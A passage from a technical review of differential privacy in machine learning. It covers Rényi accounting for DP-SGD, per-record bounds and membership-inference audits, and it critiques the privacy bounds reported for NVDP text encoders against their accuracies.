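With p = 0.01 and σ = 1, this is 0.00017, compared with 1 without sampling. Adding up 10,000 steps at each order and converting the totals at δ = 10⁻⁵ gives:

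| Order | One step | 10,000 steps | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00017 | 1.7 | 13.2 |
| 4 | 0.00036 | 3.6 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 0.038 | 383 | 384 |

The sharp rise at order 10 illustrates a threshold that Wang and colleagues identified for subsampled mechanisms. At low orders, the divergence is roughly proportional to p². At high orders, the average of e^((α−1)L) depends mostly on rare outputs that are very unlikely unless the record was in the batch, so sampling reduces the divergence much less.

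The guarantee covers the release of the weights after every step, not just the final ones. Accountants that track the full privacy loss distribution usually give a smaller ε than Rényi accountants. But Bok (2026), in *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?*, found that a new Rényi bound gave a smaller ε in many, but not all, settings where batches have a fixed size and adjacent datasets differ by one replaced record. An accountant that tracks the full distribution needs a pair of distributions that is at least as bad as the true pair at every threshold at once. A Rényi accountant needs this only at one order, so it can use a milder pair.

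### Bounds for individual records

DP-SGD often makes models substantially less accurate (*Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, 2026), so it matters whether its ε overstates the leakage. The standard analysis bounds the length of every record's gradient by the clipping limit C, but records that the model already fits well usually have much shorter gradients.

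*Per-instance Differential Privacy* (2017) introduced a guarantee for one fixed dataset and one fixed record. The maximum over all datasets and records is ordinary DP. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Gradients Look Alike*, applied the idea to DP-SGD with Rényi divergence. For a single step, they replace C with the length g of the record's own clipped gradient, so the order-2 bound becomes

ln[ 1 + p²(e^(g²/(σC)²) − 1) ].

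If g were a tenth of C throughout the 10,000 steps in the example and the noise were unchanged, the order-2 total would fall from 1.7 to 0.01, and the best ε from 7.5 to 0.49.

Adding up the privacy loss across training steps is harder, because g depends on the current weights, which are random. In *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022) measured gradients along the actual training run and treated its intermediate weights as fixed, so the guarantee holds only for that sequence of weights. Ordinary Rényi composition doesn't treat the weights as fixed, but it assumes the worst possible weights at each step, which removes most of the benefit of measuring g.

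Thudi and colleagues prove a composition theorem that averages over the weights that training is likely to reach. Their proof uses Hölder's inequality to separate the last step from the earlier ones, then repeats this for each earlier step. Each separation raises the Rényi order for the steps that remain, so the earliest steps have the highest orders. A parameter of the theorem controls this growth. Setting it to three times the number of steps keeps every order below twice the original, but makes the average depend more on bad cases.

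The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, mostly with DP-SGD at a standard guarantee of ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵, and Rényi order 8. Many records had better bounds than the standard one, and for some, ε improved more than tenfold. Most of the gain came in the second half of training. In the first few steps, the new bound was worse than the standard one because of the higher Rényi orders, so a record whose gradients don't shrink quickly may gain nothing overall.

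The evidence is narrower for whole training runs than for single steps. For MNIST, Thudi and colleagues used ten training runs to estimate each step's contribution to the total, for 100 records in one direction of the divergence and for ten records in both directions. The tenfold gains on CIFAR-10 appear in the distribution of single-step bounds for 500 records.

Records that the model misclassified benefited least, especially late in training, because their gradients stayed large. Yu and colleagues had found the same pattern with their weaker guarantee. Most records had a lower ε than the worst-case bound, but ε was higher for records with a higher training loss. On CIFAR-10, the average ε was 44.2% higher for the class with the lowest accuracy than for the class with the highest. When the model classified gender from photographs of faces, the average ε was 35.1% higher for the racial group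 with the lowest accuracy than for the group with the highest.

Per-record analysis measures differences in privacy risk between records but doesn't reduce them. *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) proposes limiting the influence of outliers more strictly, since attacks on them succeed more often. In *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025), a modified DP-SGD narrowed the gap in risk between groups, but its accuracy on two image datasets was about two percentage points lower than that of ordinary DP-SGD.

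### Audits of the most exposed records

An upper bound limits how well any attack can do. Measuring the success of an actual attack requires an audit, usually by membership inference, in which an attacker guesses whether a given record was in the training set. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) shows how much the audit's result depends on averaging over records.

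Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 image classifiers, each trained without a privacy defence on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The attacker compares a model's output on an image with the outputs of other models, some trained with that image and some without it. When the attack wrongly flagged 0.1% of the images outside the training set as members, it correctly flagged 4% of those inside. They then measured success for each image separately. At the same false-positive rate, the attack detected the most exposed image 99.9% of the time when it was in the training set.

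Any pure DP guarantee that allows this result must have an ε of at least ln(0.999/0.001), or about 6.9. Using the 4% average instead would give a lower bound of only 3.7, and adding well-protected records can reduce that average without helping the exposed one. In an extreme example, a mechanism reveals only whether one particular record was in the training set. Averaged over 50,000 records, the attacker's true-positive rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most 0.002 percentage points, even though that one record has no protection.

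The most exposed images were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as people labelled "truck" or a boat on land. This agrees with the finding that misclassified records gain least from per-record bounds. The two studies are compatible because Thudi and colleagues bounded the leakage of DP-SGD, while the 99.9% comes from models trained without it. But per-record bounds computed on a random sample can miss the worst case, since a sample of 500 from 50,000 records has a 1% chance of including the most exposed one.

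Because training thousands of models for every audit is impractical, Aerni and colleagues insert 500 canaries, records designed to be as exposed as the worst real ones, and train 64 models with random subsets of them. Randomly mislabelled images were nearly as exposed as the most exposed real image, whereas the 500 most exposed real images together gave a true-positive rate of only 63%.

Tests of five defences with this method showed that earlier evaluations had underestimated their leakage by about a factor of ten. None of the five has a formal guarantee. A version of DP-SGD with comparable accuracy leaked less than any of them, even though it used so little noise that its formal ε was too large to give a meaningful guarantee.

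One of the five cases was an encoder trained without labels, with a simple classifier on top. Mislabelled canaries are useless for auditing such an encoder because its training never uses the labels. A standard attack on the classifier's predictions can also miss what the encoder has memorised. An auditor therefore has to design both the canaries and the attack for the encoder.

More recently, Kim, Varshney and Alabi (2026), in *Optimal Guarantees for Auditing Rényi Differentially Private Machine Learning*, estimated the Rényi divergence itself. They trained models on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD, with and without a canary, and recorded each model's loss on the canary. For any function f of that loss,

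D_α(P‖Q) ≥ α/(α−1) · log E_P[e^((α−1)f)] − log E_Q[e^(αf)],

and the two sides are equal when f is the privacy loss. A neural network searches for the f that makes the right-hand side as large as possible. Overall, this gave higher lower bounds than earlier audits that see only the final model, particularly at low and moderate orders.

These experiments use the method only at orders up to 2, because its estimates become unreliable at higher orders, so they can miss rare, large privacy losses. Sampling error matters even at low orders. The simplest confidence bound in the paper subtracts ln(1/β)/(α−1) from an estimate that averages the exact likelihood ratios, where α is the order and β is the allowed chance of error. For 95% confidence, the amount subtracted is 3.0 at order 2 and 30 at order 1.1. Kim and colleagues also derive intervals that shrink as the number of trained models grows, but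 these apply to the best value that their chosen class of networks can reach, which may be below the true divergence.

### Why a per-record bound can't simply be published

People whose records are weakly protected would want to know that, but a per-record bound can itself leak private data, as the Bayesian ε can. A high bound can reveal that a record is unusual, and the bound also depends on everyone else's records because they shaped the encoder's weights.

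Redberg and Wang (2021), in *Privately Publishable Per-instance Privacy*, give an example in which publishing the loss removes all protection. An organisation counts the people in a dataset who have some condition and releases the count with Gaussian noise. An attacker who isn't in the dataset asks how large the privacy loss from this output would be if their own record, which would raise the count by 1, were added. For a true count Q and an output o, the size of that loss is

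|2o − 2Q − 1| / (2σ²).

Suppose Q = 40, σ = 10 and o = 47.3. The organisation reports a loss of 0.068, and the attacker solves the equation for Q and gets 40 or 53.6. Q is a count and must be a whole number, so the attacker knows it is 40.

Keeping the bounds secret avoids this problem, and Thudi and colleagues point out that a purely internal audit leaves DP-SGD's privacy guarantee intact. The guarantee can fail if the developer acts on the audit, for example by removing the least protected records and training again. The choice of records to remove depends on the private data and affects the new weights, and the accounting for DP-SGD doesn't include this dependence. To restore a guarantee, the developer would have to bound how much one record can change the audit's results and how much those results can change the final model.

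Redberg and Wang publish a noisy function that lets people enter their own data and get a bound on their privacy loss. Publishing the function adds some privacy loss, which they keep small and include in the total. Their method covers models with a convex training objective, such as logistic regression, so it doesn't extend to a neural encoder.

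## Variational text encoders that report a Rényi bound

Nonparametric variational differential privacy (NVDP) is a method for sharing text as noisy token vectors. El Zein and Henderson proposed it in January 2026 and measured its privacy by the Rényi divergence between the code distributions of different texts. Their figures apply to the text that a user encodes, not to the training records.

### From token vectors to a code

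NVDP uses BERT-Base to turn each token into a vector of 768 numbers. An additional transformer layer maps each vector to a pseudo-count and the parameters of a Gaussian, which has a separate mean and variance for each coordinate. The pseudo-count sets how much weight the token's vector tends to get in the code.

This design comes from the nonparametric variational information bottleneck (NVIB). Henderson and Fehr (2022) developed NVIB in *A Variational AutoEncoder for Transformers with Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck* to limit the information in a sequence of vectors of any length. A transformer reads such a sequence by attention, which compares a query vector with every vector in the sequence and returns a weighted average. Henderson and Fehr showed that treating the sequence as a probability distribution with a spike at each vector gives the same average. The query is then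 a noisy observation of one draw from that distribution, and attention computes the expected value of the draw given the query. Under this interpretation, attention also works when Gaussians replace the spikes.

To penalise information, the bottleneck needs a prior over such distributions. Henderson and Fehr used a Dirichlet process, which generates random mixtures with no fixed limit on the number of vectors. Their prior draws vectors from a standard normal distribution and has a pseudo-count of 1. Each token then counts as a fractional observation that updates the prior.

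Suppose a text has three tokens with pseudo-counts of 2, 1 and 0.5. The prior adds a pseudo-count of 1, which brings the total to 4.5, so the tokens' expected weights are 44%, 22% and 11%. The remaining 22% goes to an extra component with the prior's Gaussian, which represents what the text leaves unknown.

Fehr and Henderson (2023) added this layer to networks that others had already trained, in *Nonparametric Variational Regularisation of Pretrained Transformers*. The mean and the log variance are linear functions of the token vector, and the log pseudo-count is a quadratic function of it. With variances near zero and little weight on the prior, the modified network produced exactly the same summaries as the original. Larger variances added uncertainty gradually.

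To produce a code, NVDP draws one weight for each component from a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are the pseudo-counts, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. It also draws one vector from each token's Gaussian and one from the prior's. The code is the list of weighted vectors, in the order of the tokens.

El Zein and Henderson made two changes to turn the bottleneck into a privacy mechanism. One was to have NVDP sample at evaluation as well as during training. The original NVIB model sampled only during training and was deterministic at evaluation, when it used the mean of the distribution.

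The other change removes the skip connection around the attention block. In an ordinary transformer, this connection adds the block's input to its output. Here it would carry the original BERT vectors past the noise. Without it, everything after the sampling step depends on the text only through the code, so later computation counts as post-processing.

### The divergence formula

Once the text is fixed, NVDP draws the weights and the vectors independently, so their divergences add:

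D_α = D_α(weights) + Σᵢ Σⱼ D_α( N(μᵢⱼ, σᵢⱼ²) ‖ N(μ'ᵢⱼ, σ'ᵢⱼ²) ).

Here i runs over the tokens and the prior component, and j runs over the coordinates of each vector. The prior component has the same Gaussian for every text, so it adds nothing to the double sum. Each remaining term is the divergence between two Gaussians with unequal variances. El Zein and Henderson's printed formula for this divergence has the two variances swapped. A text of 100 tokens has 76,800 such terms.

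For the weights, let k be the list of pseudo-counts for x, and k' the list for x'. The Dirichlet density is a product of powers of the weights divided by a constant B(k), which is

B(k) = Γ(k₁) · … · Γ(kₙ₊₁) / Γ(k₁ + … + kₙ₊₁),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The product P^α Q^(1−α) is again a product of powers, with αk − (α−1)k' in place of k. Its integral is therefore another value of B, and

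D_α(weights) = [ ln B(αk − (α−1)k') − α ln B(k) ] / (α−1) + ln B(k').

The result is finite only if every entry of αk − (α−1)k' is positive. At order 1.1, each pseudo-count for x' must be less than 11 times the corresponding pseudo-count for x. The same factor limits the ratio of variances.

A text with a single token shows how the weights leak information. Suppose the prior has a pseudo-count of 1, and the token has a pseudo-count of 1 for x and 2 for x'. For x, the token's weight is then uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For x', weights near zero are rare, so a very small weight is strong evidence for x. The divergence from x to x' is 0.36 at order 1.1 and infinite at order 2, even if the two token vectors have identical distributions.

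The formula compares tokens by position, the fifth token of one text with the fifth token of the other. Inserting a word at the start of a sentence shifts every later token, so two nearly identical sentences can have a large divergence. Comparing by position is appropriate because the recipient sees the order. A true Dirichlet process has no order, so El Zein and Henderson describe their formula as an upper bound on the divergence between two Dirichlet processes. The data-processing inequality supports this, since shuffling the tokens or merging them into a mixture can't increase the divergence.

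When two texts differ in length, the length alone could distinguish them, so El Zein and Henderson pad the shorter one with tokens that have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and pseudo-count 0. However, the weight formula isn't defined at a pseudo-count of 0. They considered treating only texts of equal length as adjacent but preferred padding, partly because it fits the Bayesian measure better.

### An average in training, a maximum in the report

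NVDP's training loss is the task loss plus two penalties, one for the Gaussians and one for the pseudo-counts. Each penalty measures how far a text's distribution is from the prior, and training minimises the average over texts. The published privacy figure is instead the largest Rényi divergence of order 1.1 between the distributions of any two texts in the test set.

Training uses the average penalty because it can be estimated from a small batch, with each text's penalty computed separately. The maximum over pairs depends on the worst pair in the whole dataset, which a batch will rarely contain. Pulling every text's encoding towards the same prior usually also brings the encodings closer to each other, but the loss does not specifically penalise the worst pair.

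The effect is visible on MRPC, a task in which the model decides whether two sentences are paraphrases. El Zein and Henderson gave both penalties the same weight and varied it:

| Penalty weight | Accuracy | Maximum divergence | Average divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 82.5% | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 83.0% | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 68.3% | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 66.5% | 0.008 | 0.002 |

Both divergences fall as the weight rises, but their ratio changes. The encoder in the last row no longer conveys anything useful. Its accuracy of 66.5% and F1 score of 79.9 are what a classifier gets by answering "paraphrase" every time.

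### Results on GLUE

El Zein and Henderson tested NVDP on six English language tasks from the GLUE collection. Besides MRPC, the tasks were rating the similarity of two sentences (STS-B), spotting duplicate questions (QQP), judging whether one text follows from another (RTE), judging whether a passage answers a question (QNLI), and classifying film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2). They trained each model five times and tested the run that did best on validation data.

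They compared NVDP with three simpler encoders of their own:

- The fixed-noise encoder condenses the text into one vector and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.55 to every coordinate.
- The learned-noise encoder also releases one vector, but training chooses a standard deviation for each coordinate. These values are the same for all texts.
- The per-token encoder (VTDP) releases one noisy vector for each token, as NVDP does. It applies an ordinary Gaussian bottleneck to each token separately and has no pseudo-counts.

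The scores are close. They are Pearson correlations times 100 for STS-B and percentage accuracies for the other tasks:

| Task | BERT without noise | Fixed noise | Learned noise | Per-token | NVDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 81.2 | 82.4 | 82.2 | 81.1 | 83.0 |
| STS-B | 86.0 | 83.9 | 83.2 | 83.6 | 85.2 |
| RTE | 65.9 | 66.9 | 65.1 | 64.1 | 64.8 |
| QQP | 87.8 | 87.3 | 86.8 | 87.6 | 88.3 |
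| QNLI | 89.0 | 89.0 | 88.9 | 87.1 | 89.5 |
| SST-2 | 92.9 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 92.3 | 91.7 |

The divergences differ much more. Each cell gives the maximum over pairs of test texts, then the average, at order 1.1:

| Task | Fixed noise | Learned noise | Per-token | NVDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 2.98 / 0.30 | 2.14 / 0.30 | 1.20 / 0.37 | 0.34 / 0.02 |
| STS-B | 1.74 / 0.14 | 1.54 / 0.14 | 6.61 / 0.77 | 1.41 / 0.10 |
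| RTE | 2.71 / 0.14 | 2.21 / 0.31 | 1.94 / 0.44 | 1.66 / 0.12 |
| QQP | 3.17 / 0.42 | 2.42 / 0.41 | 0.85 / 0.14 | 1.14 / 0.03 |
| QNLI | 3.17 / 0.30 | 2.54 / 0.23 | 1.80 / 0.68 | 0.75 / 0.06 |
| SST-2 | 2.30 / 0.38 | 2.28 / 0.23 | 0.37 / 0.15 | 0.19 / 0.01 |

If the noise is fixed, the equal-noise formula converts these figures into distances between means. The MRPC maximum of 2.98 puts the means of the two most distinguishable texts 2.3 standard deviations apart, so an observer choosing between them would be right 88% of the time. The average of 0.30 corresponds to 0.74 standard deviations and a success rate of 64%.

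NVDP has the lowest average on all six tasks and the lowest maximum on five. On QQP, the per-token encoder has a lower maximum than NVDP but an average more than four times as high. On MRPC, the per-token encoder's average is 18 times NVDP's, but its maximum is only 3.5 times NVDP's. NVDP's maximum is between 12 and 37 times its average, depending on the task, compared with 2.5 to 9 times for the per-token encoder. NVDP therefore protects typical pairs of texts much better than the worst ones.

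The comparison with fixed and learned noise also may not hold at orders other than 1.1. Both baselines use the same noise for every text, so their divergence at order 1.1 determines their divergence at every other order. For example, the fixed-noise maximum of 2.98 becomes 5.4 at order 2. NVDP's variances and pseudo-counts depend on the text, so its figure of 0.34 at order 1.1 does not bound its divergence at order 2.

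El Zein and Henderson also report a Bayesian ε at δ = 10⁻⁵, calculated with Triastcyn and Faltings's accountant. The accountant takes the worst input x and aggregates over the alternatives x'. For the models in the tables, NVDP's values range from 10.70 on MRPC to 20.93 on STS-B. Encoders whose printed divergence is zero still have values of about 10.4 to 10.6, so most of a value such as 10.70 is unrelated to how far apart the texts are.

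Bayesian ε and maximum divergence can rank the encoders differently. The learned-noise encoder has a lower Bayesian ε than NVDP on STS-B, RTE and QNLI, but a higher maximum divergence on all three. On QNLI, its Bayesian ε is 10.95, compared with 12.10 for NVDP, but its maximum divergence is more than three times NVDP's.

El Zein and Henderson conclude that NVDP combines high accuracy with strong privacy guarantees, and they describe their privacy budgets as practical. They credit the bottleneck with learning which information the task needs and adding noise to the rest. The per-token encoder's results support their argument for treating the sequence as a whole. On MRPC, its accuracy is only 74.8% at a Bayesian ε of 10.6, while NVDP's is 83.0% at an ε of 10.70.

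### Limits on the encoder's parameters

NVDP places no limits on its means, variances or pseudo-counts. El Zein, Kumar and Henderson (March 2026) reported in *Nonparametric Variational Differential Privacy via Embedding Parameter Clipping* that these parameters can drift to extreme values. The worst-case divergence then grows, and its calculation can become numerically unstable. They clip all three parameters to limits derived from the divergence formula.

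The limit on the means bounds the squared distance in the Gaussian terms. If a token's mean vector is longer than a chosen radius C, the encoder shortens it to length C and keeps its direction, so the means of any two tokens are at most 2C apart. El Zein and colleagues tried several radii on validation data and chose the smallest that kept the score near its peak, since a smaller radius gives a tighter bound.

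The chosen radii range from 2 to 10. El Zein and colleagues say that tasks with less training data usually benefit from a smaller radius, but their own settings fit this poorly. STS-B, one of the smaller datasets, has the largest radius, and SST-2, one of the larger ones, has the smallest when used with BERT-Base.

At order 1.1, the divergence becomes infinite when the ratio of two variances reaches 11, so the standard deviations need a lower limit. El Zein and colleagues set this limit at √((α−1)/α) times the prior's standard deviation, or 0.30 times at order 1.1. If no standard deviation exceeds the prior's, the ratio can't exceed 11, and the divergence is infinite only if the ratio is exactly 11.

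El Zein and colleagues' method sets no matching upper bound on the standard deviations. They argue that training imposes one, because the task loss pushes the noise down to make the code more informative, and the bottleneck penalty pushes it up only as far as the prior's value.

Pseudo-counts have a lower limit because the logarithm of the gamma function goes to infinity as its argument approaches zero, which destabilises the divergence and the gradients. They have an upper limit because large pseudo-counts make the weights vary so little that a small difference between two texts becomes easy to detect. If a token and the prior both have a pseudo-count of 1, the token's weight can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, but if both have 100, it is usually within 0.07 of one half.

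El Zein and colleagues know of no closed formula for the best pseudo-counts, because some terms of the divergence favour large values and others favour small ones. They cap the pseudo-counts at 0.5 to 1, about the same size as the prior's. They say the lower limit should be a small positive number, but list it as 0 in their settings.

### Results with clipping

The tests covered five of the GLUE tasks with BERT-Base, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Base, a later encoder of a similar design. Each cell shows the result without clipping, then with it:

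| Task | BERT-Base score | Maximum | BERT-Large score | Maximum | RoBERTa score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 83.0 → 81.6 | 0.34 → 0.013 | 85.0 → 85.4 | 0.611 → 0.313 | 87.8 → 86.4 | 0.937 → 0.286 |
| STS-B | 85.2 → 85.7 | 1.41 → 0.423 | 85.1 → 86.8 | 2.993 → 0.384 | 88.4 → 88.6 | 0.819 → 0.245 |
| RTE | 64.8 → 65.0 | 1.66 → 0.956 | 69.2 → 69.7 | 0.846 → 0.109 | 70.6 → 71.3 | 0.528 → 0.494 |
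| QNLI | 89.5 → 89.7 | 0.75 → 0.533 | 92.2 → 92.2 | 1.277 → 1.015 | 92.1 → 92.2 | 0.891 → 0.118 |
| SST-2 | 91.7 → 91.1 | 0.19 → 0.223 | 94.3 → 93.6 | 0.529 → 0.122 | 95.1 → 94.7 | 3.007 → 1.267 |

Clipping lowered the maximum in 14 of the 15 comparisons and also raised the score in nine of them. The exception was SST-2 with BERT-Base, where the maximum rose slightly while the Bayesian ε fell from 10.90 to 10.80. El Zein and colleagues conclude that clipping improves the trade-off between privacy and accuracy and makes the divergence "provably bounded".

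The comparisons use each model's best setting, and the penalty weights often differ. Clipping helps partly because the encoder stays accurate under a heavier penalty. With BERT-Base and a weight of 0.1, clipping raises accuracy on MRPC from 68.3% to 81.6%. On QNLI at the same weight, it raises accuracy from 49.5%, no better than guessing, to 88.2%. The maximum divergence reported for that last result is only 0.004, although a divergence that small should leave a classifier very little information to use.

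The full results for BERT-Large on MRPC include a case where the average gives no warning of the maximum:

| Penalty weight | Accuracy, unclipped | Maximum / average | Accuracy, clipped | Maximum / average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 84.6% | 1.555 / 0.150 | 85.4% | 0.313 / 0.029 |
| 0.01 | 85.0% | 0.611 / 0.087 | 83.3% | 2.891 / 0.084 |
| 0.1 | 66.5% | 0.026 / 0.006 | 82.1% | 0.020 / 0.006 |
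| 1 | 66.5% | 0.004 / 0.001 | 81.3% | 0.021 / 0.008 |

At a weight of 0.01, the two encoders have nearly the same average, but the clipped encoder's maximum is almost five times as high. That maximum is also nine times the clipped encoder's maximum at 0.001, even though the penalty is ten times heavier. Because the average is 0.084, at most 2.9% of the pairs can have a divergence as large as 2.891. The Bayesian ε doesn't reflect the increase in the maximum either, falling from 10.54 to 10.53 between the first two rows. El Zein and colleagues list this result without discussing it, and their main comparison uses the clipped model from the first row.

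The maximum can also fall while the average rises. With RoBERTa on SST-2 and a weight of 0.001, clipping cuts the maximum from 3.007 to 1.267 but raises the average from 0.107 to 0.139. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that clipping had made this encoder less private.

### Speech and later work

El Zein and colleagues also applied the method to speech. They used Wav2Vec2, a speech encoder that produces a vector for each short stretch of audio, to identify which of 45 languages a speaker was using. They trained on about 22,000 utterances and tested on about 6,000. Clipping lowered the maximum divergence from 4.044 to 3.567 and the Bayesian ε from 10.46 to 9.90, while the F1 score fell from 83.7 to 82.6.

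They describe this as a substantially tighter guarantee, but the maximum fell by only 12%. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of clipping, because the penalty weight also differed: 0.01 for the unclipped model and 0.000001 for the clipped one. The result does suggest that clipping can replace much of the penalty, since the clipped model had a slightly lower maximum with almost no penalty. They give no average divergence for speech.

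*SHARD* (Kurilenko, 2026) mentions nonparametric variational noise among defences for embeddings but doesn't test it. Its experiments show that a formal guarantee can make search much worse. Kurilenko adds Gaussian noise to document embeddings, calibrated to a stated ε for replacing one document by another. At ε = 1, the ranking score was at most 0.011 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The noisy embeddings matched the retrieval quality of Kurilenko's main method only at ε = 32,768, where an attacker with the original embeddings could match at least 99.5% of the noisy ones to the right document.

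Search is harder to reconcile with privacy than the tasks in the NVDP experiments, because a search engine has to distinguish thousands of documents, while a paraphrase classifier needs at most one bit about each input. An encoder trained to keep that bit can discard nearly everything else. Neither NVDP paper tests a task that requires keeping more of the text.

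## Checking whether a reported bound can be true

A classifier that reads only noisy codes can be accurate only if the codes for different classes differ. A text encoder's published accuracies therefore imply a minimum divergence between its codes, which readers can compare with the published upper bound.

### A cap on accuracy

Suppose a task has two equally common classes, positive and negative, and a classifier answers "positive" whenever the code falls in a set S. Write P₊ for the distribution of codes over all positive texts and P₋ for the distribution over all negative ones. The accuracy is then

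½ · P₊(S) + ½ · [1 − P₋(S)] = ½ + ½ · [P₊(S) − P₋(S)].

The difference in the last bracket is an average over all pairs of one positive and one negative text. For a single pair, the difference is at most the total variation distance T, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two texts give to any set of codes. Pinsker's inequality, which van Erven and Harremoës state for a distance twice as large as T, gives

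T ≤ √(KL/2).

The KL divergence is at most the Rényi divergence of any higher order. So if every pair of texts has a divergence of at most D at order 1.1, or at any other order above 1,

accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ · √(D/2).

The cap holds for every classifier, however large, because classifying a code is post-processing. It rises to 100% at D = 2, so it rules nothing out when D is 2 or more.

The calculation also works in reverse. If a classifier is right with probability a on both classes, its answer is "positive" with probability a for one class and 1 − a for the other. The KL divergence between these two answers is

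(2a − 1) · ln[a/(1 − a)],

and by the data-processing inequality, some pair of texts must have at least this divergence. Unequal error rates don't lower the requirement, because D has to hold in both directions.

### The published results

The two papers on nonparametric variational differential privacy (NVDP) report the maximum divergence at order 1.1 over all pairs of test texts and the accuracy on the test set, which are the figures needed for this test. The caps and required divergences below are calculated from those figures and appear in neither paper.

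| Encoder and task | Reported maximum | Accuracy cap | Reported accuracy | Divergence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVDP, SST-2 | 0.19 | 65% | 91.7% | 2.0 |
| NVDP, QNLI | 0.75 | 81% | 89.5% | 1.7 |
| Per-token encoder, SST-2 | 0.37 | 72% | 92.3% | 2.1 |
| Clipped BERT-Base, QNLI | 0.004 | 52% | 88.2% | 1.5 |
| Clipped BERT-Large, SST-2 | 0.122 | 62% | 93.6% | 2.3 |
| Clipped BERT-Large, RTE | 0.109 | 62% | 69.7% | 0.33 |
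| NVDP, RTE | 1.66 | 96% | 64.8% | 0.18 |

Only the last row passes. The gaps in the other rows are much too large to be due to chance, which could shift the accuracy by a few percentage points at most on test sets of more than a thousand texts. The clipped encoder's accuracy on QNLI requires a divergence nearly 400 times the reported maximum.

When the classes are unequal, the cap becomes p + (1 − p) · √(D/2), where p is the share of the larger class. On MRPC, where always answering "paraphrase" is right 66.5% of the time, the clipped BERT-Base encoder has a reported maximum of 0.013. This would cap its accuracy at 69%, but its reported accuracy is 81.6%.

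The average divergence gives an even lower cap on accuracy. Because the square root is concave, the average of T over pairs from opposite classes is at most √(D̄/2), where D̄ is the average divergence over those pairs. In a balanced task, about half of all pairs come from opposite classes, so D̄ is at most about twice the overall average. For NVDP on SST-2, the overall average is 0.01, which caps accuracy at about 55%.

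The simplest baseline, the fixed-noise encoder, also fails the check. It adds the same Gaussian noise to every text, so its exact cap on accuracy is Φ(Δ/(2σ)), where Δ is the largest distance between two means. On SST-2, its reported maximum divergence of 2.30 implies that Δ is 2.04σ, which gives a cap of 85%, below the reported accuracy of 91.3%. Using its average divergence of 0.38 instead lowers the cap to 72%.

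The reported D therefore can't be the full divergence between the classifier's inputs for different texts. For any encoder and any training method, if accuracy on a balanced two-class task is 91.7%, a valid worst-case bound must be at least 2.0.

### Possible reasons for the gap

One possibility is that the calculation scaled the divergence down. The divergence of a code is a sum over all tokens and coordinates, and dividing by either number would make it far too small. In the derivation of their clipping rule, El Zein and colleagues write the term for the means as

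(α/2) · ‖μ − μ'‖² / ‖σ'‖²,

where σ' is a vector of 768 combined standard deviations. The correct term divides each coordinate's difference by its own standard deviation before squaring and adding. If all the standard deviations are equal, the version in the derivation is 768 times too small. Multiplying the 0.004 for QNLI by 768 gives 3.1, which would be enough for the reported accuracy.

The training penalty could be another source of scaling. In *Learning to Abstract with Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck* (2023), the penalty multiplies each token's Gaussian term by that token's share of the total pseudo-count, which turns a sum over tokens into a weighted average. This is harmless in a training objective, but a privacy calculation that reused the weighting would understate the divergence of a long text by a large factor.

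The formula that El Zein and Henderson printed in January also wrongly uses the prior's standard deviation in its logarithm instead of the other text's. With a prior standard deviation of 1, the formula gives two identical Gaussians of standard deviation σ a divergence of ln σ per coordinate, which should be 0 and is negative whenever σ is below 1. The March paper uses the other text's standard deviation there.

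The classifier may also receive information that bypasses the noise. El Zein and Henderson removed the skip connection around the attention block for this reason, but the query could also carry such information. According to the documentation of an earlier software package, Idiap Research Institute's *Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck (NVIB)* (2023), the query in self-attention comes from the original output, and only the keys and values come from the noisy layer. If NVDP kept this arrangement, the original token vectors could still influence the result. The package also uses only the means at evaluation, whereas NVDP is meant to sample then too. An NVDP run that kept the package's default would have measured accuracy without noise.

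These explanations could apply together. The fixed-noise encoder has no pseudo-counts and releases a single vector, so a fault confined to NVDP's attention or weights wouldn't explain that encoder's result.

El Zein and colleagues published their code in the repository NVDP-Clipping. To find the cause, a reader would need to check whether the code sums or averages the divergence over coordinates and tokens, where the attention queries come from, and whether sampling stays on during evaluation.

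An experiment could also test the reported maximum of 0.19 directly. If it is right, then given a code from one of two known SST-2 texts, no test can identify the source correctly more than 65% of the time. An experimenter could pick one positive and one negative review, draw thousands of codes from each and train a classifier to tell them apart. A success rate clearly above 65% on new codes would disprove the figure without using any results from the original task.

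### The floor under the Bayesian ε

The Bayesian ε in both papers is computed with Triastcyn and Faltings's accountant, as ε = [c(λ) + ln(1/δ)] / λ. The privacy cost c(λ) is never negative because a divergence is never negative, so ε can't fall below ln(1/δ)/λ. At δ = 10⁻⁵ and λ = 1.1, this floor is 11.51/1.1 = 10.47. On the classification tasks, encoders with a reported divergence of zero have ε close to this floor, so the accountant evidently divided by 1.1. Values near 10.5 are therefore mostly determined by the choice of δ and λ.

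An encoder that ignores its input has a true ε of 0. Triastcyn and Faltings's method would report a value close to 0, because it lets the analyst choose λ, and the floor shrinks as λ grows. With λ fixed at 1.1, the floor hides most of the relative difference between encoders. On MRPC, NVDP's 10.70 is only 15% lower than the fixed-noise encoder's 12.58. Subtracting the floor leaves 0.23 and 2.11, a ninefold difference.

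The choice of 1.1 is a problem because El Zein and Henderson use λ for the order of the divergence, but in the accountant λ is the multiplier, and the matching order is λ + 1. If 1.1 is the order, the multiplier is 0.1 and the floor is 115. If 1.1 is the multiplier, the divergence must be computed at order 2.1, because that is the order that determines the average of e^(1.1L). Combining a multiplier of 1.1 with a divergence of order 1.1 isn't valid, since the divergence at order 2.1 can be far larger.

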